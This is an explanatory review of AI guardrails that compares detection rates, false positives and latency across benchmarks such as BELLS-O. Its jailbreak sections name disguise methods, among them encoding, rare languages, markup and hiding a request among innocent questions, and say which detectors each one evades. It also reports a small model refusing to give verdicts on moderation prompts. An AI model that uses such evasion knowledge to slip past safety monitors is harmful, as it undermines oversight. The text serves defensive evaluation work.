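# Comparing AI guardrails on detection and speed: combined scores, their limits, and the choice of thresholds

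## What a guardrail does, and how its errors and delay are described

A guardrail is a detector outside an AI model that screens text going into or out of the model. Some authors call it a guard model or supervisor. For each item, it returns a decision to allow or block. Companies that put a large language model behind a chatbot or coding tool add guardrails because training the model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable. People keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text the model receives, often in a web page, email or document, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user.

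### Before the main model, after it, or both

An input guardrail examines the prompt before the main model processes it. If it blocks the prompt, the user gets a stock refusal and the operator doesn't pay to generate an answer. An output guardrail examines the response before the user sees it, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of an image generator that turns a harmless prompt into an inappropriate picture. Some products screen only the prompt or only the response, and others screen both. A single guard model can score both in one call.

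A guardrail's position affects the delay it adds. An output guardrail has to wait for the main model to write something, and the operator may have to hold the text back while the guardrail checks it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of defences against jailbreaks, ran the same guard models in both positions and measured a longer delay after the main model than before it. Most of the input guardrails tested added almost no delay. In some cases the added delay was negative, because the main model doesn't have to answer a blocked prompt.

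### The main kinds of detector

Detectors differ in speed mostly because they differ in how much computation they do for each item.

Pattern rules need the least computation. They compare the text with fixed words or character patterns, which takes almost no time, but they miss attacks in a new form. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail whose first step uses such rules to detect encoded text and known attack templates. That step takes less than 0.1 milliseconds (ms) per request.

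The rest of Reflex-Guard is a small classifier that works on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A compact neural network computes the embedding, and a simple statistical classifier then labels the text harmful or harmless. On a Tesla T4, a modest graphics card, the embedding took 35.27 ms and the fastest of seven classifiers added 2.32 ms. Choosing a different classifier therefore cannot reduce the total delay below the embedding time.

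Fine-tuned guard models are language models trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. Each decision needs a full pass through the model, so larger models take longer. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives 9.2 to 9.5 ms for Meta's small Llama Prompt Guard 2 on an H100, a data-centre card, and cites earlier measurements of more than 57 ms for the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Guard models stay quick if they answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word). A language model processes its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, so a one-token verdict adds little to the time spent processing the input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 ms per call for such a system in production.

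An operator can also prompt a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful. These models are usually much larger than specialised guardrails and often run behind a remote interface. Some also write out their reasoning before the verdict, and each extra token adds delay. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails. Only one general model, a small one at 0.43 seconds, took less than half a second, while almost no specialised guardrail took longer than that. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports 0.038 seconds for one small classifier and up to 8.6 seconds for general models with reasoning.

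A probe is a small classifier that works on the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main model produces these numbers anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own short calculation. This work at Google DeepMind contributed to probes that now screen live Gemini traffic. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared delays on one consumer graphics card. Separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms, a probe that ran its own pass took 26 ms, and the same probe took 4 ms when it shared the main model's pass. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language models used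 as monitors. However, someone who rents a model through an interface that hides its activations cannot attach a probe to it.

These times come from different hardware and different test set-ups, so they give orders of magnitude and should not serve as a ranking.

### Counting the errors

A detector can make two mistakes. It can let a harmful item through, or it can block a harmless one. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and gets these counts:

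| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- Recall, also called the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 947 / 1,000, or 94.7 percent.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector wrongly flags: 54 / 1,000, or 5.4 percent. Some authors report the complement, specificity, which here is 94.6 percent.
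- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful: 947 / (947 + 54), or 94.6 percent.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 94.7 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 from recall alone.

Recall uses only the top row of the table, and FPR uses only the bottom row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless items the tester chose to include. F1 also depends on this mix because it is calculated partly from precision.

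Recall means little without the FPR, since a program that blocks everything has a recall of 100 percent and is also extremely fast. Some real detectors come close to this. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0 percent of injected texts but also flagged 69.0 percent of harmless ones, many of them ordinary how-to documents whose instructions look like an attacker's. Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 95.3 percent of jailbreaks at an FPR of 81.9 percent. That FPR depends partly on their labels, which count a harmless request inside a jailbreak-style wrapper as harmless. An operator who wants to block all such wrappers would count many of those flags as correct.

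### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors first compute a score for each item, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector blocks every item whose score reaches it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A detector's recall and FPR at a given threshold are its operating point. A general model that answers only yes or no has no score to compare with a threshold, so it has a single operating point for a given prompt.

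In a toy example, four harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector blocks two harmful prompts and one harmless prompt, for a recall of 50 percent and an FPR of 25 percent. At 0.25, it blocks three harmful prompts and two harmless ones, so recall rises to 75 percent and the FPR to 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises recall to 100 percent and leaves the FPR at 50 percent, because no harmless prompt scores between 0.15 and 0.25.

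The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such points as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. In the toy case, the harmful prompt scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

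AUROC needs no threshold, but it therefore gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. Researchers often also report recall at a fixed low FPR, typically 1 percent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that performance at low FPRs is what matters when a guardrail screens every output of an agent's tools, since harmless outputs vastly outnumber injected ones. The two measures can differ widely. When the harmless test items were everyday instructions, ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.99 and a recall of 80 to 95 percent at 1 percent FPR, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Against XSTest, a set that includes safe prompts with alarming words, the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86, while recall at 1 percent FPR fell to between 15 and 31 percent.

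### Describing the delay

Guardrail latency is the time the detector takes to return a decision. Added delay is the extra time the user waits because of the guardrail, which Wang and colleagues compute as the system's average response time with the guardrail minus its average without it. Latency and added delay can differ. For example, when the operator runs the input check at the same time as the main model, some or all of the check's latency doesn't add to the user's wait.

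Latency varies from request to request, so any single figure for it is a summary. The mean is the total time divided by the number of requests. Half of requests take no longer than the median, or P50, while 95 percent take no longer than P95 and 99 percent no longer than P99. In the end-to-end test by Ahmed and colleagues, the version of Reflex-Guard with a logistic-regression classifier had a P50 of 40.85 ms, a mean of 53.17 ms and a P99 of 325.80 ms. A few slow requests pulled the mean well above the median. If a service with one million requests a day had the same spread, about 10,000 requests a day would take longer than 326 ms.

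The acceptable delay depends on the application. *Persona Guardrail* sets its limit as a fixed fraction of the time the host application already takes, which comes to under 100 ms for 90 percent of calls. Ahmed and colleagues also take 100 ms as the limit for real-time use.

### One million requests a day

The counts in the table above match the 94.7 percent recall and 5.4 percent FPR that Ahmed and colleagues report for the same version of Reflex-Guard. Those rates look good on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but for most services the share of live traffic that is harmful, called the base rate, is far below one half.

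Take a service with one million requests a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. That makes 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. The detector catches 947 attacks and misses 53. It also blocks 5.4 percent of the harmless requests, about 53,900. Of the roughly 54,900 requests that it blocks, 947 are attacks, so precision is 1.7 percent. The detector is the same one that had a precision of 94.6 percent in the table, and only the mix has changed. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

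precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The actual false positive rate (FPR) may be a little higher than the stated 5.4 percent. The precision and recall that Ahmed and colleagues publish for this version imply an FPR between about 6.5 and 8.3 percent, depending on the mix of prompts used to calculate them. At 8.3 percent, the service would wrongly block about 83,000 requests a day.

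The result depends heavily on the base rate, and 0.1 percent is an assumption. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, roughly 7 percent are toxic, and at that rate the same detector would have a precision of about 57 percent. But low base rates are a common concern in attack detection, and they reduce the precision of better detectors too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. They calculated that its precision would be 0.893 with 90 harmless inputs to every 10 attacks, and 0.070 with 999 harmless inputs to every attack, a ratio they consider realistic. In a similar example from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of 0.004 when 0.1 percent of cases are attacks.

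Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. When 2 percent of cases were attacks, that last detector had a precision of 0.117 if all the other cases were plainly benign and 0.039 if all of them were hard to tell from attacks. An FPR measured on easy prompts will therefore be too low for a detector whose users, such as security engineers, send harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

For half of its blocks to be correct in the million-request example, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.095 percent, less than one fiftieth of its actual rate. A second detector with the same recall and latency but an FPR of 0.05 percent would wrongly block about 500 requests a day instead of 53,900. The two would look equal to anyone who compared only their recall and latency.

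In practice, detectors rarely tie like this. Waibl and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the more usual dilemma: one detector catches 95 percent of attacks, costs a dollar per call and adds three seconds, while another catches 90 percent, costs a tenth of a cent and adds 100 ms. Ahmed and colleagues propose settling such cases with a single number, the Reflex Efficiency Score, which combines recall and latency but leaves out the FPR. Other developers avoid part of the choice with a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, stronger one. Either way, someone has to decide how many missed attacks are acceptable for a given saving in time, and how many harmless requests the service can tolerate blocking.

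## What guardrail comparisons report and what they leave out

Papers about guardrails often begin by saying that earlier comparisons measured detection and ignored speed. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluations measure how many jailbreaks a guardrail stops and frequently omit its false positives and the computation it needs. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, from the same year, similarly criticises work that optimises for a single goal. In 2026, Waibl and colleagues described existing benchmarks as often biased towards vendors and lacking figures for cost and latency.

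The complaint was fair in 2024. It is much less fair now, partly because of these three works.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

GuardBench, published by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez in 2024, brings together 40 safety datasets for testing guard models. Waibl and colleagues point out that it reports neither cost nor latency. The benchmark can therefore help an operator find an accurate model, but not one fast enough to run while a user waits.

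Wang and colleagues proposed the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework, which measures three things together. Utility is the FPR. Efficiency covers the "extra delay" the guardrail adds and the extra graphics-card memory it needs at its peak. Security covers the pass guardrail rate and the attack success rate. The pass guardrail rate is the share of jailbreaks that the guardrail lets through, or 100 percent minus recall. The attack success rate is the share that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the main model. If a guardrail misses 20 of 100 jailbreaks and the main model refuses 15 of those, the pass guardrail rate is 20 percent and the attack success rate is 5 percent. Because the attack success rate counts the main model's refusals in the guardrail's favor, it can't be compared with a recall figure from another paper. The framework defines all five measures but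 doesn't set their relative weights.

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* reports F1 and mean latency for 22 set-ups: five open-source guardrails, five commercial services, and four general models with three prompts each. Five test sets consist of attacks, and five others test whether the guardrail lets legitimate requests through, including PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

In these results, slower judges were not consistently better. Compared with a detailed prompt without reasoning, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its mean latency on the attack sets from 1.5 to 4.8 seconds and lowered its F1 on four of the five sets. With reasoning, Mistral Large's latency rose from 1.6 to 8.7 seconds, and its F1 on a set of advanced jailbreaks fell from 0.963 to 0.789. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all five attack sets when it reasoned, but its latency rose from 0.6 to 1.9 seconds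 and its F1 on PHTest fell from 0.957 to 0.821.

The fastest detector in the comparison, iad-v3, took about 0.04 seconds. On the advanced jailbreaks its F1 was 0.991, against 0.988 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning, which took about 200 times as long. The small detector did worse on legitimate requests, scoring 0.619 on a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts, against 0.972 for Claude. The comparison also has a conflict of interest, because all five authors work at Enkrypt AI, which makes iad-v3. One of the attack sets comes from the same group.

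These tables give F1 without separate columns for recall and FPR, so readers have to work out which kind of error each detector makes. Microsoft's Azure service scored 1.000 on three of the five sets of legitimate requests, but 0.010 on one attack set and 0.077 on another. This suggests it rarely flagged anything in those sets. Someone who saw only the 1.000 scores and the latency of 0.07 seconds would think it nearly ideal.

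Other comparisons from the same period also report speed. The AI Guardrails Index (2025) gives latency and F1 for 24 systems in six categories. Waibl and colleagues note that its publisher sells guardrails and that the publisher's own products top most categories. CircleGuardBench (2025) includes speed in a combined score. A March 2026 study of language-model judges reports an F1 of 0.871 with a latency of about 4 seconds and an F1 of 0.844 with a latency of 1.5 seconds. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, working with NVIDIA, published a comparison whose title lists latency alongside safety and refusal.

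### How BELLS-O tests 33 guardrails

The most detailed of these comparisons is BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised. It reports recall, FPR, latency and cost for 33 guardrails from 17 developers. None of its authors sells a guardrail.

The guardrails are either specialised guardrails or general models. Each general model received one short instruction, to answer 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not. The comparison covers 24 systems on harmful prompts, 23 on harmful responses, and 19 on jailbreaks and prompt injections. The newest general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026.

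Waibl and colleagues used eight datasets:

| Task | Dataset | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Prompts | 1,100 | 300 |
| Content moderation | Responses | 1,000 | 300 |
| Jailbreaks | In-house set | 5,507 | 899 |
| Jailbreaks | BET | 8,233 | 836 |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 |
| Jailbreaks | In-the-Wild | 1,364 | none |
| Prompt injection | deepset | 263 | 399 |
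| Prompt injection | Malignant | 199 | 1,367 |

Content moderation here means undisguised requests and answers. The prompts cover 11 kinds of harm, with 100 prompts for each. Some were written by hand, some came from existing datasets, and some were written by a language model. The test data includes only items that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The in-house jailbreak set is built from 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless. Each was disguised in up to nine ways, such as encoding the letters, translating it into a rarely used language, or burying it in a list of innocent questions. BET is a tool that combines several such disguises in one prompt.

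In the content moderation tests, nearly every guardrail ran five times, and the results hardly changed between runs. The larger uncertainty comes from the size of the test sets, so each rate in the rankings has a 95 percent interval. A detector that flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts could still have a true FPR of up to 1.3 percent. For the earlier example of a service with one million requests a day, that would mean up to 13,000 wrongly blocked requests daily. The test can therefore distinguish an FPR of 0 from one of 7 percent, but it cannot show whether a detector is good enough for traffic in which attacks are rare.

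The jailbreak and injection tests ran only once. Their intervals also need more care, because thousands of prompts can share a few underlying requests. All 836 harmless BET prompts wrap the same sentence, so Waibl and colleagues give no interval for the FPR on that set.

Their first run also revealed a problem that could affect other benchmarks. Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, caught about 97 percent of the harmful prompts and came first by a wide margin. But a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. When they had an unrelated model rephrase those prompts, Ministral's recall fell to 94 percent and no other guardrail's score changed much. They concluded that Ministral had been responding to the writing style of a related model.

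### Content moderation: little difference in recall, a large one in speed

For each task, Waibl and colleagues name a top group. It contains the guardrail with the highest recall and any of the next four whose recall is not significantly lower in a paired test on the same prompts. The general models in these groups are Ministral 3B, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download and run.

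| Task | Guardrail | Class | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | Latency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | specialised | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.19 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| | Ministral 3B | general | 92.9 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Harmful responses | Ministral 3B | general | 96.1 | 6.9 | 0.44 |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | specialised | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| | GPT-5.2 | general | 95.4 | 0.0 | 1.12 |
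| | gpt-oss-120b | general | 94.6 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| | PolyGuard-Qwen | specialised | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3 | 81.9 | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.6 | 14.4 | 0.21 |
| | PIGuard | specialised | 92.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

On harmful prompts, an operator hardly has to choose between recall and speed. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from the Qwen team, has the highest recall, no observed false positives and lower latency than either general model in its group. Its recall lead over them could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is much clearer. The typical specialised guardrail is about five times as fast as the typical general model. Part of that difference comes from the set-up, because many specialised guardrails ran on a local graphics card while the general models were accessed over a network. Among systems accessed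 over a network, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

Ministral 3B has the highest recall on responses, but its 0.3-point lead over Qwen3Guard is within the margin of error. It also wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of the harmless responses, while Qwen3Guard flagged none. At Ministral's rate, a service with one million responses a day, 0.1 percent of them harmful, would wrongly block about 69,000 responses a day.

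The two classes differ less clearly in cost. Running Qwen3Guard on one prompt at a time cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts, more than either general model in its group. Processing prompts in large batches on a cheaper card reduced this to $0.004. A busy service could therefore run it for very little, but a service with little traffic would pay for a card that sits idle.

Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its first place also depends on Waibl and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall on prompts would have been 82.3 percent, and it would have ranked seventeenth of 24. Deciding how to count this label is the same kind of decision as choosing a threshold.

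ShieldGemma 2B, the fastest guardrail on prompts at 0.03 seconds, had no false positives but a recall of only 18.3 percent. Its threshold may partly explain the low recall, since a ShieldGemma model had a far higher recall at an FPR of 1 percent in the test on everyday instructions mentioned earlier. A table with one operating point per detector can't show whether a low recall comes from a weak model or a cautious threshold.

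Overall recall also hides low recall on some types of harm. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5 percent of harmful prompts, but only 66.6 percent of those about self-harm. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 95 percent of the prompts about physical harm and 38 percent of those about scams and manipulation. For a mental-health service or a bank, these category figures matter more than the average, but they are less certain because each is based on about 100 prompts.

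### Why general models do better on jailbreaks

The results on jailbreaks are quite different. Lakera Guard holds its place in the table, despite its very high FPR, because the table ranks guardrails by recall alone. The next guardrails by recall are general models. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5 percent of jailbreaks at an FPR of 15.9 percent and took 1.25 seconds, while gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2 percent at an FPR of 14.7 percent and took 2.46 seconds. Every specialised jailbreak detector in the test had a mean FPR above 25 percent, with a median of 50.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for general models.

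Waibl and colleagues think that specialised detectors react to what an attack looks like, while general models take in more of the request's meaning. Their breakdown by technique supports this. When they buried requests in computer-style markup, PIGuard flagged every request, harmful or harmless. When they encoded the letters, it flagged 79.5 percent of the harmful requests and 79.0 percent of the harmless ones. For both techniques, its verdict is almost useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When they made an attack look ordinary by placing the harmful question in a list of innocent questions and answers, PIGuard and both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7 percent.

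General models have a milder form of the same weakness. They wrongly flagged a median of 43.5 percent of the harmless requests in computer-style markup. They also missed most harmful requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, with a median recall of 10.1 percent. PIGuard and LLM Guard, the specialised detectors that caught most of these, also flagged at least 88 percent of the harmless pictures.

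As with Lakera Guard, the FPRs of the other specialised detectors depend on the choice to label harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as harmless. They are also a poor guide to false positives in everyday traffic, where few harmless prompts are wrapped like an attack. Prompt Guard 2's mean FPR exceeds 25 percent only because of BET, whose harmless prompts repeat one sentence in many different jailbreak wrappers.

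Specialised detectors regain the lead on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1 percent at an FPR of 0.3 percent, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2 percent at 2.6 percent. Recognising an attack by its form helps here because a planted instruction is an attack even if it asks for something harmless. But the general models were at a disadvantage because they were asked only whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. A model that correctly called a planted but mild instruction harmless was therefore marked as missing an attack. Most of the gap comes from the deepset data, which contain many such mild instructions. PIGuard caught 85.2 percent there and gpt-oss-120b 44.5 percent. On the Malignant set, PIGuard's lead over GPT-5.2 was only 99.0 to 96.0 percent. Instructing the general models to look for injection might close part of the gap, but Waibl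 and colleagues did not test this.

The best class of detector therefore depends on how closely the task matches what the specialised models learned. Plain harmful requests fall into fairly stable categories that a small model can learn. Disguised requests require a broader understanding of text, which slows detection. This qualifies an earlier finding by Mariaccia and colleagues (2025) that general models did better than commercial guardrails when simply asked whether a query was harmful.

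More capable general models mostly flagged fewer harmless prompts. In five of six pairs from the same family, the newer or larger model had a lower FPR on jailbreaks, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 had an FPR of 12.5 percent and a recall of 86.4 percent, while GPT-5.2 had an FPR of 15.9 percent and a recall of 90.5 percent.

Several of these figures depend on scoring rules that a summary table would not show. When the provider's own safety system blocks a text before the model answers, Waibl and colleagues count the block as a "harmful" verdict. This gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an FPR of 14.4 percent on jailbreaks, while leaving those cases out would give 3.5 percent. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on 19.7 percent of the content-moderation prompts, often because it refused to discuss them, and its recall of 61.9 percent covers only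 the rest. Results also depend on the wording of the instruction. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5 to 84.5 percent and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9 to 86.1 or 89.8 percent, depending on the version.

BELLS-O also leaves out attacks spread over several turns of conversation, tool-using agents, borderline requests and live traffic.

### Why latency was missing for so long

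Some of the reasons are practical. A researcher can measure detection offline by downloading public datasets, running the detector on hundreds of items at a time, and calculating recall and FPR from the saved verdicts. Such a run doesn't show how long a single user would wait. Waibl and colleagues processed 512 items at a time when they repeated the content-moderation tests on local guardrails, so they had to measure latency in a separate run with one item at a time.

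Latency also depends on the hardware, the settings and the text. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* reports that ThinkGuard, a guard model that can explain its verdicts, took a mean of 3.7 seconds on legitimate requests and 0.5 seconds on attacks. Waibl and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds for the same model with a tight limit on output length. PIGuard's 0.21 seconds in the table is an average over six datasets. The model took about 0.03 seconds on each of five datasets and 1.1 seconds on In-the-Wild, where the prompts are long. Readers have reason to distrust a latency figure reported without these details, and a careful author may prefer to leave such a figure out.

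Many commercial guardrails are available only through an online API, so the measured time includes network delay, and the provider can change the system at any moment. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's recall on responses rose by 7.8 points and its FPR on prompts rose from 16.0 to 20.3 percent, most likely because the vendor updated it. Some free accounts allow fewer requests than one full test needs, and two commercial guardrails were unavailable during the evaluation. The comparison also leaves out the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic builds around its own models, because other companies cannot use them as a separate product.

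Vendors have the easiest access to their own systems, and they wrote some of the first comparisons that include timings. Their measurements may well be correct, but they choose the competitors, settings and test data, and they market their products partly on speed.

Finally, authors can save work by copying the scores of older guardrails from other papers. This is defensible for recall or F1 if the test set and scoring rules are the same, but even small differences in scoring matter. ThinkGuard's recall, for example, rose by about nine points between two rounds of BELLS-O, mainly because of a change in how its answers were read. A copied latency is much less useful because it was measured on someone else's machine. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* uses earlier latency measurements for the larger guardrails in its comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference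 in speed comes from the models.

### Measures without an agreed weighting

By 2026 an operator can often find latency reported next to detection, but there is still no agreed way to weigh one against the other. On jailbreaks, replacing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini would lower recall from 90.5 to 81.5 percent, but it would also cut the false positive rate from 15.9 to 7.6 percent, save 0.3 seconds per call and reduce the cost to a tenth. Waibl and colleagues report the four measures separately and leave the choice to the operator, because the right balance depends on the application. Wang and colleagues look for balanced guardrails but don't define how much extra delay is acceptable for a point of recall. CircleGuardBench combines accuracy and speed in one score, but the other comparisons have not adopted its formula, and two of them could still rank different guardrails first even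 if all their measurements matched.

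## Measuring the delay a guardrail adds

To weigh delay against detection, an operator needs to know how much delay the guardrail adds in their own service, which may differ from the latency in a comparison table. The user's wait also depends on where the operator places the check and what the main model is doing while the check runs. The examples below show that a guardrail that takes 250 ms can add nothing to the wait, while one that takes 130 ms can add six seconds.

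### From request to verdict

Suppose an application sends each prompt to a guard model on another server. The prompt crosses the network and, if the server is busy, waits in a queue. The server then splits the text into tokens. The model runs the whole prompt through all its layers in one forward pass, which yields the first token of the verdict. Each further token takes another pass. Finally, software on the server turns the output into a decision, either by comparing a score with the threshold or by reading a label such as "unsafe", and sends the decision back over the network.

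guardrail latency = network + queue + tokenising + forward passes + decision

Tokenising and the decision usually take little time, so most differences come from the other three terms.

How long the forward passes take depends on the GPU, the length of the text and the number of tokens the model writes. If a model needs 10 ms per token, 200 tokens of reasoning before the verdict add two seconds. Waibl and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off or used the lowest available setting. Artificial Analysis tested some guard models both with and without reasoning. Long prompts can add as much delay as reasoning. PIGuard, for example, took 1.1 seconds on In-the-Wild.

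Model size does not reliably predict these times. In BELLS-O, the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard both took 0.19 seconds per prompt on the same type of card. On responses, the small model took 0.05 seconds and the large one 0.13. The small model was almost four times as fast on responses as on prompts, even though the responses were longer, which suggests that something other than the text changed between the two runs.

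Delays are harder to interpret when a guardrail runs on a remote service. Waibl and colleagues called two of OpenAI's open models through the same provider. On the content-moderation prompts, gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b took 1.80 seconds. The provider's servers could explain the difference, or the smaller model may generate more text before its verdict. Someone who ran both models on their own hardware might find the smaller one faster.

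### Two timing protocols

Artificial Analysis and Waibl et al. both timed guardrails separately from their accuracy tests, sending one request at a time. Their set-ups otherwise differ in ways that affect the results.

| | Artificial Analysis | Waibl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | The same 450 prompts for every model, 150 from each of three datasets | Full datasets, such as 1,400 content-moderation prompts |
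| Warm-up | 20 requests, discarded | Not part of the stated timing rule |
| Models on own hardware | B200-class cards, timed on the serving machine | One H100 card, computing time only |
| Models behind an API | OpenAI's moderation service only | 19 systems, with calls from one US server |
| Published figure | Average | Average |

The warm-up matters because a server's first requests can include one-off work, such as preparing the model's computations for the card. If the first of 450 requests took 30 seconds, it would add about 67 ms to the average. Discarding these first requests gives an accurate measure of the delay on a server that is always running, but it leaves out a real delay if the operator shuts down idle servers and restarts them when a user arrives.

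Artificial Analysis ran both the general models and the specialised guardrails on its own GPUs, so its comparison between them excludes network time. OpenAI's moderation service looks slower because its timing does include the network. BELLS-O's timings include network time for every system called through an API, but not for those run locally. The server that made the API calls also had restrictions on its outgoing traffic. Waibl and colleagues expect lower delays for a service hosted close to the application on a less restricted network, and warn that their "absolute numbers do not transfer" to other deployments.

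The gap between specialised guardrails and general models is more reliable, because it remained when Waibl and colleagues compared only the systems they called through an API, all from the same server.

The absolute delay measured for the same guardrail can vary considerably between tests. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 took 0.29 seconds per prompt through an API. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to check the actions of AI agents and measured between 0.13 and 0.45 seconds per call, depending on the benchmark. An operator with a limit of 300 ms could therefore accept or reject the model depending on which measurement they used.

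### Batching and load

A graphics card uses its capacity much better when it processes many texts at once than when it processes them one at a time. Waibl and colleagues ran ten local guardrails both ways, singly on an H100 and in batches of 512 on an older A100. For the batched runs, they divided the time for a full pass by the number of prompts. They used the median of five passes, which excludes the warm-up in the first.

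| Guardrail, on prompts | One at a time (ms) | Batched, time per prompt (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 190 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 190 | 10.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 30 | 7.2 |
| ThinkGuard | 180 | 70.7 |

Across prompts and responses, the time per text fell by a median factor of 16 (range 2 to 97). The gain is in throughput, the number of texts the card handles per second. A user still doesn't get a verdict in 2 ms, because each text waits for its batch. If 512 prompts at 10.3 ms each finish together, each one takes about 5.3 seconds, compared with 0.19 seconds for a prompt run alone. A vendor that advertises the batched time per text as latency is therefore quoting a delay that no user experiences. Many servers shorten the wait by adding new requests to a batch already in progress, but each request still takes longer on a busy card than on an idle one.

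A service that receives one million requests a day averages 11.6 per second. A card that takes 0.19 seconds per request can handle only 5.3 per second, so the operator needs at least three cards or some batching. In practice the operator needs more capacity than that, because traffic has peaks.

Queues also grow long before a card reaches its limit. For requests that arrive at random and each take the same time *S*, a standard formula gives the average wait in the queue, where *u* is the share of time the card is busy:

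average queueing time = *u* × *S* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

When *S* is 0.19 seconds, the average wait is 0.02 seconds at one request per second, 0.30 seconds at four, and 1.8 seconds at five. The guardrail's total latency therefore rises from 0.21 seconds at one request per second to 2.0 seconds at five, with the same model, card and prompts. Both protocols send one request at a time, so they cannot measure this increase. An operator has to repeat the timing at the service's expected traffic.

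### Placing the input check

If the guardrail checks the prompt before the main model starts, an allowed prompt waits for the full guardrail latency. The operator can instead start both at once and hold back the main model's output until the verdict arrives. The user then waits only if the guardrail takes longer than the main model needs to produce its first token. With guardrail latency *G* and time to first token *F*:

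added delay, one after the other = *G*

added delay, side by side = max(0, *G* − *F*)

The example below assumes a main model that produces its first token after 400 ms. The last two guardrail latencies are those of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 on BELLS-O prompts.

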